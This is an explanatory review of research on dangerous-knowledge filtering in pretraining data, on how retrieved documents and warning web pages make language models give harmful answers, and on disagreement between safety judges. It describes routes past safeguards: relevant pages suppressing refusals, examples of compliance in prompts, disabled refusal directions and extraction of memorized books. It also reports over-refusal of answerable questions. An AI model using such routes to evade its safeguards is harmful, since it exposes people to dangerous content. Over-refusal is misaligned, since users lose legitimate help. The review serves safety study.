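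In *Deep Ignorance*, the list of terms caught about 98% of the unwanted documents in a labeled test set. The test set was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the filter may have missed a larger share of the unwanted documents among ordinary web pages. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a slight rise in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. They could compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but this made the models worse at everything else.

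Removing single tokens lets a developer cut a dangerous sentence and keep the rest of the page. Roland and colleagues instead train a model so that what it learns about each sensitive subject goes into a separate module, which the developer can switch off. When only some of the sensitive texts had labels, this method removed the unwanted knowledge far better than filtering did.

A capable model might also work out the missing facts from the general science that remains. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become less effective in very large models, which might learn a subject from the few texts that slip through or from a handful of examples in the prompt. So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, but this has been observed only up to 5 billion parameters. The scaling experiments also mostly measured how well models predict text, which gives little evidence of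 what a much stronger model could deduce through long reasoning.

Rathi and Radford add that a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer gives monitoring systems more to detect than one that recalls it. This would help only a company that runs the model and can read its reasoning.

### Useful knowledge lost

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. In their two labeled test sets, 42% and 56% of the documents flagged by the list of terms were harmless. Adding the classifier reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. The weak filter removed documents including a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics, and an account of a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

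Losing the basketball article hardly matters, but the filter also removed medical research, including papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* would not detect whether filtering had made a model worse at advising a liver specialist. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering reduced performance most in harmless chemistry and biology, but they saw no significant drop at their chosen setting. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering out medicine slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect other subjects.

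*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that for large language models, using no filter can be better than using any filter. The paper studies filters meant to improve a model's general quality when training text is scarce, and a developer might accept some loss of quality for safety. But if large models benefit even from poor text, discarding 8% of the documents may reduce quality more in a leading model than it did in a small one.

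A developer can limit the loss by keeping the knowledge available to some users. With Roland and colleagues' modules, a company can train one model and switch on its virology knowledge only for approved researchers. In their experiment with five combinations of subjects, training the single model took a fifth of the computing needed to train five separately filtered models.

### Toxic text and the recognition of harm

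Some researchers argue that a model needs to see harmful text to learn what to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than the unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model with some understanding of harmful behavior is better at resisting it.

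O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' models, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. These models are small, and a larger one might behave differently.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn them. A tendency to insult people or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. This is a hypothesis, but it accounts for both sets of findings.

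Rathi and Radford tested whether removing a subject from a model's training data makes it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. They trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

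They think the first model succeeded because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because it is mostly ordinary words. The filtered models were also worse at distinguishing branches of medicine. Such a model could refuse a whole subject, but it would probably struggle to give the partial answers that safe-completion training is meant to produce, because it could not identify which details are dangerous.

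### Harms that need no special facts

Filtering cannot do much about persuasion, harassment or frauds that depend on a plausible story. To write a threatening message or a false plea for money, a model needs fluent language and some sense of how people react, which it can learn from novels, letters and advertisements. A developer who removed every text that teaches these skills would have little left to train on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

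Leaving dangerous texts out of training can still help when a harmful answer depends on a particular fact. A model that was not trained on a person's home address cannot recall it, though it may be able to write that person an abusive letter.

Computer crime falls in between. Roland and colleagues isolated what their model learned from research papers on cybersecurity. But adding a security flaw to a program, as in Carleo and colleagues' experiment, also takes ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a coding assistant would want to remove.

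## The same harmful questions asked with and without documents

Companies use retrieval-augmented generation for tasks such as answering customers' questions from a manual. If a model is instructed to rely on harmless documents, its answers ought to be at least as safe as they are without documents. Two experiments tested this by asking the same harmful questions with and without documents. In both, documents that contained dangerous material made unsafe answers much more likely. The experiments had conflicting results for harmless documents on the same subject as the question.

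### Unsafe answers without documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine public test sets. The questions cover 16 kinds of harm, including malware, misinformation and unlicensed legal advice. For the settings with documents, a keyword search picked the five most relevant of about 20 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every answer safe or unsafe.

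The table shows the percentage of answers labeled unsafe when the model had no documents and when it had documents and was told to use only those. The overall rate with documents is calculated from the two columns to its right, using a sum explained below.

| Model | No documents | With documents, overall | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
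| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 38.8 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

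Without documents, the harmful rate ranged from 0.3% to 38.5%, but these rates are a poor measure of how much each model knew. Llama-3-8B scored 0.3% because it refused almost everything. Zephyr, a version of Mistral whose makers removed the safety training, refused far less. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The users in this test asked for harmful material directly, and the past-tense experiments suggest that gentler wording would have produced much higher rates from some of the same models.

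Adding documents sharply raised the rate of unsafe answers for eight of the eleven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe, Zephyr was already so unsafe that documents made little difference, and Gemma's rate fell slightly for a reason unrelated to safety. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing models to use their own knowledge alongside the documents barely changed the rates.

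Many of the questions that got unsafe answers without documents also got them with documents, and adding documents led to unsafe answers on new questions. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to about 17 questions without documents and about 510 with them. It had handled at least 490 of those 510 safely without documents, so a developer who tested it only that way would have missed them. Based on the rates for Mistral v0.3, up to 55% of the questions it answered unsafely with documents could be ones it also answered unsafely without them.

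Apart from Gemma, the models ranked in mostly the same order of safety with and without documents. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Testing without documents may therefore be a fair way to choose between models, but a model's rate of harmful outputs without documents is a bad estimate of its rate with them.

### Unsafe answers after safe documents

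To check whether the Wikipedia paragraphs themselves contained dangerous material, the researchers had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B examine them. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and most of those were about malware.

The overall harmful rate is an average of the rates with safe and unsafe documents, weighted by how often each occurred. The vertical bar means "given":

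P(unsafe answer) = P(safe documents) × P(unsafe answer | safe documents) + P(unsafe documents) × P(unsafe answer | unsafe documents)

For Llama-3-8B, this gives:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

Safe documents contributed 7.48 of the 9.15 percentage points, so about 82% of the unsafe answers followed safe documents. An unsafe set was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but unsafe sets were rare. If the company running the system replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, and the model then treated those questions like the rest, its harmful rate would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without documents.

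The 31.5% and 7.9% figures come from different questions, so some of the gap between them may be due to that difference. Unsafe documents mostly turned up for questions about malware, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest subjects without documents.

The 82% also doesn't measure how much of the harmful content came from the weights. When An and colleagues examined a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents, they found that models sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, models turned a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit, and used a text on countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech. In other cases, the models ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added dangerous material from their weights. To find out how common each behavior was, researchers would have to trace the details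 of each answer to a document or to the weights.

In a test on harmless questions, the researchers gave models five random paragraphs unrelated to the questions. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it almost never used its own knowledge, while Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% and Llama-2-70B 21.1%. If Llama-3-8B used its own knowledge just as rarely on harmful questions, most of its unsafe answers must have reused material from the documents. But the documents for the harmful questions were relevant, and relevant documents may make a model more likely to draw on its own knowledge than random ones do.

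A single document noticeably raised the rate of harmful outputs, and adding more tended to raise it further. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't cover summarizing sources, because it mostly uses requests without documents. Yu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their search agents. However, jailbreak prompts that worked without documents failed when An and colleagues used them with documents.

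### Documents with and without the answer

In the first experiment, the search program determined what each model saw, so a "safe" set of paragraphs could be closely relevant, partly relevant or useless. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves to vary one thing at a time.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find Wikipedia articles with information that someone could misuse and write questions that the articles would answer. Each question came with a summary of the harmful answer. The final set has 346 questions on 20 kinds of harm, from fraud and cyberattacks to explosives and self-harm. Five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered every question under four conditions:

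- with no documents, using only the model's own knowledge
- with the article that contained the answer
- with articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer, here called on-topic documents
- with random harmless articles, on subjects such as gardening

GPT-4.1 mini checked whether the documents supported the answer to each question. It rated the answer-bearing articles as fully supporting the answer for 57.8% of the questions and partly supporting it for the rest. It rated none of the on-topic sets as even partly supporting the answer.

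The table shows how often the models gave the correct harmful answer. A judge model compared each reply with the reference and counted it as correct if it gave at least one of the specific facts or one workable procedure, even if it included warnings. The judge agreed with human annotators on 95% to 96% of a sample of 100 replies.

| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | On-topic documents | Random documents |
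|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Without documents, the models recalled the harmful answer to between about 6% and 25% of the questions. These figures are lower limits on how many of the answers were stored in the models' weights. Supplying the answer in documents raised the range to between 41.0% and 90.7%.

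The same five models also answered harmless questions from another test, with and without a document containing the answer. With the document, they got 82% to 92% right, so all five could find and use a fact in a text. Phi-4 scored highest, at 91.9%, but it gave only 41.0% of the harmful answers when they were in the prompt. Refusals probably explain most of that difference. Ministral did slightly better on the harmful questions (90.7%) than on the harmless ones (84.4%), so its safety training seems to have prevented few harmful answers once they were in the prompt. The two tests score answers differently, so small gaps mean little, but Phi-4's gap of about 50 points is hard to explain by scoring alone.

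Across five models, Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that those better at reading harmless documents tended to give fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.70. They had expected the opposite. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that a developer can make a model good at using documents without making it equally likely to repeat dangerous ones.

### Correct answers and harmful answers

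The table shows accuracy. To measure harm, the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers labeled it unsafe: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma (from Google) and WildGuard (from the Allen Institute for AI). Across all models and conditions, about 24% of answers were accurate and about 17% were labeled unsafe.

The classifiers missed some accurate answers because these described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser think many of them deserved a warning label. In other cases, the model added a disclaimer. Ministral, for instance, presented techniques for spreading misinformation as for educational purposes only and then described them in detail. The disclaimer would not make the techniques less useful to someone who wanted to spread misinformation.

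An answer can also be unsafe without being accurate, which matters for the main conflict between the two experiments' results. All five models' answers were judged harmful most often when the models had the document containing the answer, and least often when they had random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral had about the same rate of judged harm as without documents, or a lower one. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher but still very low, and only Qwen's was clearly higher.

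Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, or about five more correct answers out of 346, so most of its additional unsafe answers cannot have contained the fact that the question asked for. One of them, about how to disperse a chemical agent, shows what the others may have looked like. Qwen refused the question when it had no documents and repeated the details when it had the right article. With on-topic articles, it said the documents lacked the information but still listed general considerations. With random articles, it said only that the information was missing.

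The list may have been of little use to an attacker, but Qwen had declined to give even that much when asked without documents. According to the check on the articles, they did not contain this content, so it presumably came from Qwen's weights. The second experiment confirmed that the behavior An and colleagues had described occurs, but found little sign of it in the other four models.

### Why the results differ

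The most important difference between the experiments may be in the questions. The first experiment included many requests to write something, such as a speech or a set of instructions. A harmless article on the subject can help a model write a misleading speech by supplying material. In the second experiment, Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked for specific facts. If an article does not contain the fact, the model can get it only from its weights. On-topic documents could therefore contribute to harm in the first experiment both by supplying material and by prompting the model to use what it already knew, but in the second mainly by prompting it.

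The second set of questions also leaves out legal, medical and other specialized advice, because whether such advice is harmful depends on context and is hard to define. Two of the three categories in which Llama-3-8B was weakest without documents were unlicensed legal practice and tailored financial advice, so many people might not find some of the unsafe answers in the first experiment dangerous. This cannot explain the whole effect, since Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose in every category with documents.

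No model appears in both experiments. The second used later models from several of the same families, including Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 3 and Phi-4 in place of Phi-3, and developers may have improved their safety training in between. Qwen, the one clear case of added harm, is from a family the first experiment did not include. The documents also differed, since one team used five short paragraphs from a keyword search and the other usually used three long extracts from the beginnings of articles.

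The harmful rate also had more room to fall in the second experiment. A model that gives unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents can hardly improve. Ministral recalled 26.0% of the harmful answers without documents, so an instruction to use only the documents could easily lower its score. But a high starting rate does not guarantee a fall, since Mistral v0.3 started at 20.5% in the first experiment and rose to about 37%.

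Both experiments changed the instructions along with the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told models without documents to answer from their own knowledge, and models with documents to answer only from the documents. Comparing the two conditions therefore measures the combined effect of the documents and the new instruction. The instruction probably lowers the number of harmful answers that models draw from their weights, while relevant documents may raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

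The models received the same instruction with on-topic documents as with random ones, so the instruction can't explain why all five gave more correct harmful answers with the on-topic documents, averaging 12.4% against 1.7%. Since the on-topic documents did not contain the answers, most of the additional correct answers probably came from the models' weights, though some may have come from hints in the articles that GPT-4.1 mini missed. The result suggests that relevant documents lead models to use dangerous knowledge even when the instructions forbid it. In most of these models, the effect was too weak to raise judged harm above its level without documents, when the instructions invited the models to use their own knowledge.

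The first experiment also suggests that banning outside knowledge did little to protect these models when the documents were relevant. Its third setting gave models the documents and let them use their own knowledge, and harmful rates stayed about as high as with the stricter instruction. To fully isolate the effect of the documents, researchers could use the same instruction in every condition. For example, they could tell the model to use its own knowledge and any documents provided, then provide none in the condition without documents.

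### Unwillingness and lack of information

With random documents, the models gave the correct harmful answer at most 3.2% of the time. As with the useless search results in Fan and colleagues' experiment, these low scores do not show what the weights held. Gemma 3 gave the harmful answer to 25.7% of the 346 questions when it had no documents and to 2.0% when it had random ones. For at least 82 questions, it therefore had the answer in its weights but did not give it when the documents were unrelated.

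*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorted refusals in public training data into those where a model should not comply and those where it cannot. Phi-4's two refusals of the question about a violent crime differ in the same way. Random documents create an unusual case of "cannot", in which the model has the knowledge but its instructions restrict it to documents that do not contain the answer. In the second experiment, refusals that cited missing information were generally least common without documents, more common with on-topic documents, and most common with random ones.

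Including a document with the answer in the prompt is a better test of unwillingness, because a response claiming that the answer is missing would then be false. The test is still imperfect because 42.2% of those documents contained only part of the answer.

Gemma 7B's low harmful rate with documents in the first experiment has a similar explanation. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. Every other model answered at least 63.6% correctly and refused at most 4.7%. Gemma 7B often failed to use the documents at all, which accounts for some of its apparent safety on harmful questions. A newer version that uses documents better could therefore be less safe.

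Models also don't reliably recognize when documents are inadequate. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline when the supplied text cannot support an answer. On its easier set of questions, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, made the right kind of refusal 73.0% of the time. On a harder set with several documents per question, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best score by any model was 47.4%. On the easier set, GPT-4o answered few of the questions it should have declined, but only because it refused too often, including on more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

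Automated labels can also miscount refusals. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort refusals by their stated reason, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 85% of a sample. In nearly all of the disagreements, the humans thought the reply was not a refusal. A typical reply began with an apology for the lack of documents and then gave an informative answer from general knowledge. A count of refusals for lack of information can therefore include some of the answers that matter most, which come from the model's weights after a disclaimer that the documents don't help.

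The two kinds of refusal are also related inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 groups of four closely matched questions. In each group, one question was unanswerable, usually because it concerned something that does not exist, and one was unsafe to answer. The other two were nearly identical to these but had ordinary answers. The researchers subtracted the activations for the answerable questions from those for the refused ones to find a direction for each kind of refusal. These directions were strongly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. They differed more in later layers, where one became associated with uncertainty and the other with safety rules.

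The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the activations. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals also recognized refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues studied gaps in what a model knows rather than gaps in its documents, but their results give another reason to doubt that a model that declines for lack of information would also decline out of caution.

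### Agreement between judges

The harmful rates in both experiments come from labels assigned by judge models, and the judges in the second experiment often disagreed. Counting how often two judges agree would be misleading because most answers are safe. Two judges that each label 90% of answers safe at random will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

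κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if two judges each label 20 of 100 answers unsafe, and both label 12 of the same answers unsafe, they disagree on 16 answers and agree on 84. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

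In the second experiment, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the two pairings with ShieldGemma had 0.47 and 0.48. Given how often each judge labeled answers unsafe, these values correspond to agreement on roughly 90% of answers for the first pair and 85% for the other two. Only about 17% of the answers were unsafe by majority vote, so the pairs that disagreed on 15% did so on nearly as many answers as the majority labeled unsafe.

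Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.56 across the three safety verdicts and the accuracy label. By a common rule of thumb, this is moderate agreement. Some disagreement is expected, since accuracy and harm are different things. But the accuracy label agreed with WildGuard (0.67) slightly better than Llama Guard did.

Much of the disagreement comes from the rules each judge applies. ShieldGemma checks answers against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. It labeled 0.2% of the answers about fraud unsafe, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard. For chemical weapons, it labeled 33.0% unsafe, more than Llama Guard (15.8%) or WildGuard (19.0%). A researcher who used only ShieldGemma would conclude that these models almost never help with fraud.

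*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models' safety verdicts on the same answers. The verdicts agreed more on violence and other overt harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the regulated advice unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give it, while the other judges were more lenient. This is another reason to treat the first experiment's harmful rates with caution, since it included such advice and relied on a single judge.

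Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether a judge gave the same verdict after they translated an answer into other languages. On regulated advice, the model Command A had 98.7% raw agreement across six languages but scored only 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It had labeled nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. When one label is very common, a few disagreements can bring alpha or kappa close to zero, so it helps to see the raw agreement as well.

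A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it sees the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges, including Llama Guard 2 and 3, on the same answers twice. The judges saw only the question and answer the first time, and also saw harmless Wikipedia documents the second time. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, often because the judge missed harm it had caught before.

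An error of that size is almost as large as the rise in Llama-3-8B's harmful rate from 0.3% to 9.2%. But it would probably make answers with documents look safer than they were, so it is unlikely to have created the rise. Disagreement between judges also affects averages less than single answers. In the second experiment, the three judges gave different absolute rates but showed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions. Small differences, including Phi-4's slight rise with on-topic documents, are less certain. That experiment also ran each question only once per condition, so a repeat could give somewhat different results.

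## Warning pages that lead a model to reveal what it already knows

The documents in the two experiments above came from Wikipedia, which mostly describes harmful acts without taking sides. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used web pages that ranged from instructions for a harmful act to arguments against it. In most of the open models tested, even pages with arguments against the act made answers more harmful on average than no page did. The researchers think the harmful content came from the models' weights and the pages only prompted the models to produce it.

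### Harmful answers without any page

Using a set-up they call AgentREVEAL, Nawal and colleagues gave 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the no-retrieval baseline, the prompt contained only the request and a standard instruction to be helpful and avoid harmful content. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

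Without a page, the average score was 1.80, and 28.7% of answers scored at least 3, the researchers' threshold for a successful attack. An appendix gives 24.6% for what appears to be the same baseline. Both percentages overstate how often the answers were dangerous, because an answer could score 3 for engaging with the request without precautions, even if it contained nothing plainly inappropriate.

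A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, and these scored 3.14 on average. Without them, the baseline would be about 1.35. Nawal and colleagues attribute the high score to the models reciting the text from memory. This is plausible, but GPT-4o scored the responses without a copy of the originals, so a model could also have scored well by inventing a convincing imitation.

Other research shows more directly that models can recite long texts. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, where the weights hold a text, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Researchers usually require a nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidences. Cooper and his co-authors had earlier extracted the whole first Harry Potter book, almost word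 for word, from Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

Safety training can hide memorized text much as it hides dangerous knowledge. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave GPT-4o detailed plot summaries of passages from 81 books and asked it to write the passages. It never copied more than 26 words in a row. But models the researchers trained further on Haruki Murakami's novels copied runs of over 460 words from other authors' books. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B also reproduced a great deal, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced very little.

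Liu and colleagues also claim that their models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper rejects this figure because it counts matches as short as five words, and because the plot summaries may have leaked some of the books' wording. He does accept the longest matching passages as genuine extraction.

### Pages that oppose the harmful act

To find pages for each HarmBench request, Nawal and colleagues had one language model write search queries and another rate how relevant each result was to the request and whether it opposed the act or helped with it. The researchers then gave each model a tool for opening web pages, told it which page to open, and asked it to fulfill the request based on the page's content.

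The table shows average harm scores. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the increase in score from no page to a relevant warning page.

| Model | No page | Relevant warning page | Off-topic warning page | Interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1.70 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 2.22 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 2.01 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
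| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 1.64 | −0.38 to 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.43 | −0.26 to 0.23 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 1.61 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.75 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.25 | 1.70 | |

Relevant warning pages raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25. Pages that opposed the act less or helped with it raised the average further, to between 2.71 and 2.91. The rise from warning pages was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

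The average rise of 0.45 is probably too high. For all four Qwen models, the difference between the two averages is above the top of the confidence interval. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B's average rose by 0.18, but its interval ends at 0.01. A likely reason is that the intervals compare the same requests with and without a page, while the baseline averages also include requests for which the researchers found no warning page. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26, which may be a better estimate.

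The off-topic pages also concerned crime or security (attacks on cash machines, an illegal drug and a flaw in the Linux operating system), but they did not raise the average score. These models therefore seem to become more compliant only when the page concerns the same subject as the request. However, this part of the test used only one warning page on each of the three subjects. Scores for Qwen 7B and 14B also rose by 0.25 and 0.33 with off-topic warnings, about a quarter and a third of their rise with relevant ones. In those two models, the tool or the instruction to work from a page probably had some effect of its own.

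The score also depended on when the model opened the page. Across all kinds of pages, it averaged 2.66 when the model opened the page after receiving the harmful request, and 2.44 when the model opened the page in response to a harmless message and received the harmful request afterward. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already begun to act on a request is less likely to refuse it.

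### Tracing the content to the page or the model

Nawal and colleagues attribute two example answers to the models' own knowledge. In one, Qwen 14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote one when given a workplace safety page on how to respond to bomb threats. The page contained no sample threat, so the model must have supplied the text. But it invented the details instead of recalling them, so the example shows a loss of refusal rather than the release of a dangerous fact.

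The other example fits their explanation less well. The request was for a false claim of genocide in an encyclopedia article about the war in Ukraine. The page was a fact-check rebutting Russian propaganda that accused Ukraine of genocide for cutting off civilians' water. Llama 3.1 8B presented the accusation as true. The researchers point to citations in its answer that were not on the page, but the page did contain the central falsehood, because a rebuttal has to describe the claim it rebuts.

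For a more systematic test, the researchers sampled 100 requests each for Qwen 7B and 14B and kept the cases in which a warning page had raised the harm score, 26 for the 7B model and 28 for the 14B. GPT-4o then scored the pages as though they were answers to the requests. The models' answers were much more harmful than the pages, averaging 4.15 for the 7B model and 4.29 for the 14B, while the pages averaged 2.35 and 1.93. Some of this gap arises because the researchers kept only cases in which harm had risen.

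They also compared wording and found that 90% of the three-word sequences in the 7B model's answers, and 88% in the 14B model's, did not appear on the page. This rules out extensive copying, but not paraphrase. If a page says "lock the back door at night" and an answer says "at night, keep the rear door locked", the advice is the same but the two share no three-word sequence. Words that the model copied from the request would also count as absent from the page.

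The researchers also compared the answers with what each model wrote when its refusals were disabled and it was given no page. They measured the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring very common words. Answers were closer to this unrestricted output than to the page in 11 of 14 cases for the 7B model (79%) and 10 of 11 for the 14B model (91%). The 14B model's answers had an average similarity of 0.344 to the unrestricted output and 0.137 to the page.

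The comparison covers few cases, and it is biased because the answer and the unrestricted output respond to the same request. They are likely to resemble each other wherever their details come from. For example, a threatening letter will usually look more like another threatening letter than like a safety manual. The comparison also includes only requests that the model could answer harmfully without a page, so it cannot show how often the page supplied something the model lacked.

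Stronger evidence comes from comparing requests that a model could answer harmfully with its refusals disabled to requests that it could not. With a warning page, the 14B model averaged 4.15 on requests it could answer and 2.25 on the rest, while the 7B model averaged 3.73 and 2.40. One would expect such a gap if the harmful content comes from the weights. After the researchers adjusted for each request's baseline score, the relationship remained clear for the 14B model (a correlation of 0.36) but was weak for the 7B model (0.12).

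The results for the 7B model are hard to reconcile with the idea that pages only trigger stored knowledge. By the paper's percentages, 19 of its 26 score increases were on requests it had not answered harmfully with its refusals disabled. Nawal and colleagues suggest that requests the model could answer already had higher scores without a page, which left less room for an increase. The pages may instead have supplied useful material. The method for disabling refusals may also have worked poorly. Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to only 27 of the 100 requests this way, while an older Qwen model with its refusal direction erased had answered about three-quarters of a different set.

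The paper's case counts also conflict. If 19 of the 7B model's 26 cases involved requests it could not answer on its own, only seven remain for the wording comparison, but the paper lists 14.

### Replacing the subject words

The strongest evidence about the trigger comes from a test in which the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each warning page, replacing words about the harmful subject with neutral placeholders but keeping the warnings and sentence structure. They then measured the probability that the tested model's first token would be one that often begins a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". The first token is informative because safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers.

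| Condition | Refusal probability, Qwen 7B | Refusal probability, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Warning page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Warning page with subject words replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The warning page sharply lowered the refusal probability, and replacing the page's subject words reversed most of the drop. The rewritten page kept the warning tone, so tone cannot explain most of the drop. Neither can the tool call, because the model also used the tool to open the unrelated page.

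Nawal and colleagues also report the results as log-odds, which show changes near 0 and 1 more clearly. For a refusal probability P, the log-odds are:

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 gives about 4.6. On this scale, replacing the subject words reversed 78% of the drop for the 7B model and 72% for the 14B model. But the unrelated page alone lowered the log-odds 29% as much as the warning page did for the 7B model and 46% as much for the 14B model. Any page may therefore weaken refusal somewhat, even when the model remains likely to refuse.

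As in the earlier experiments with documents, some of the restored refusals may reflect missing information instead of caution, and the first token alone is not enough to tell which. The sample is also unclear, because the researchers report 50 cases per model in which a warning page had raised harm, but their pool contained only 26 such cases for one model and 28 for the other.

These tests are stronger evidence that a page's subject matter weakens refusal than that all the harmful content comes from the model's weights. The weights probably supplied much of it, since the answers were far more harmful than the pages. But warning pages often describe the act they warn against, so some harmful details may have come from the pages, and none of the tests traced individual details to their source.

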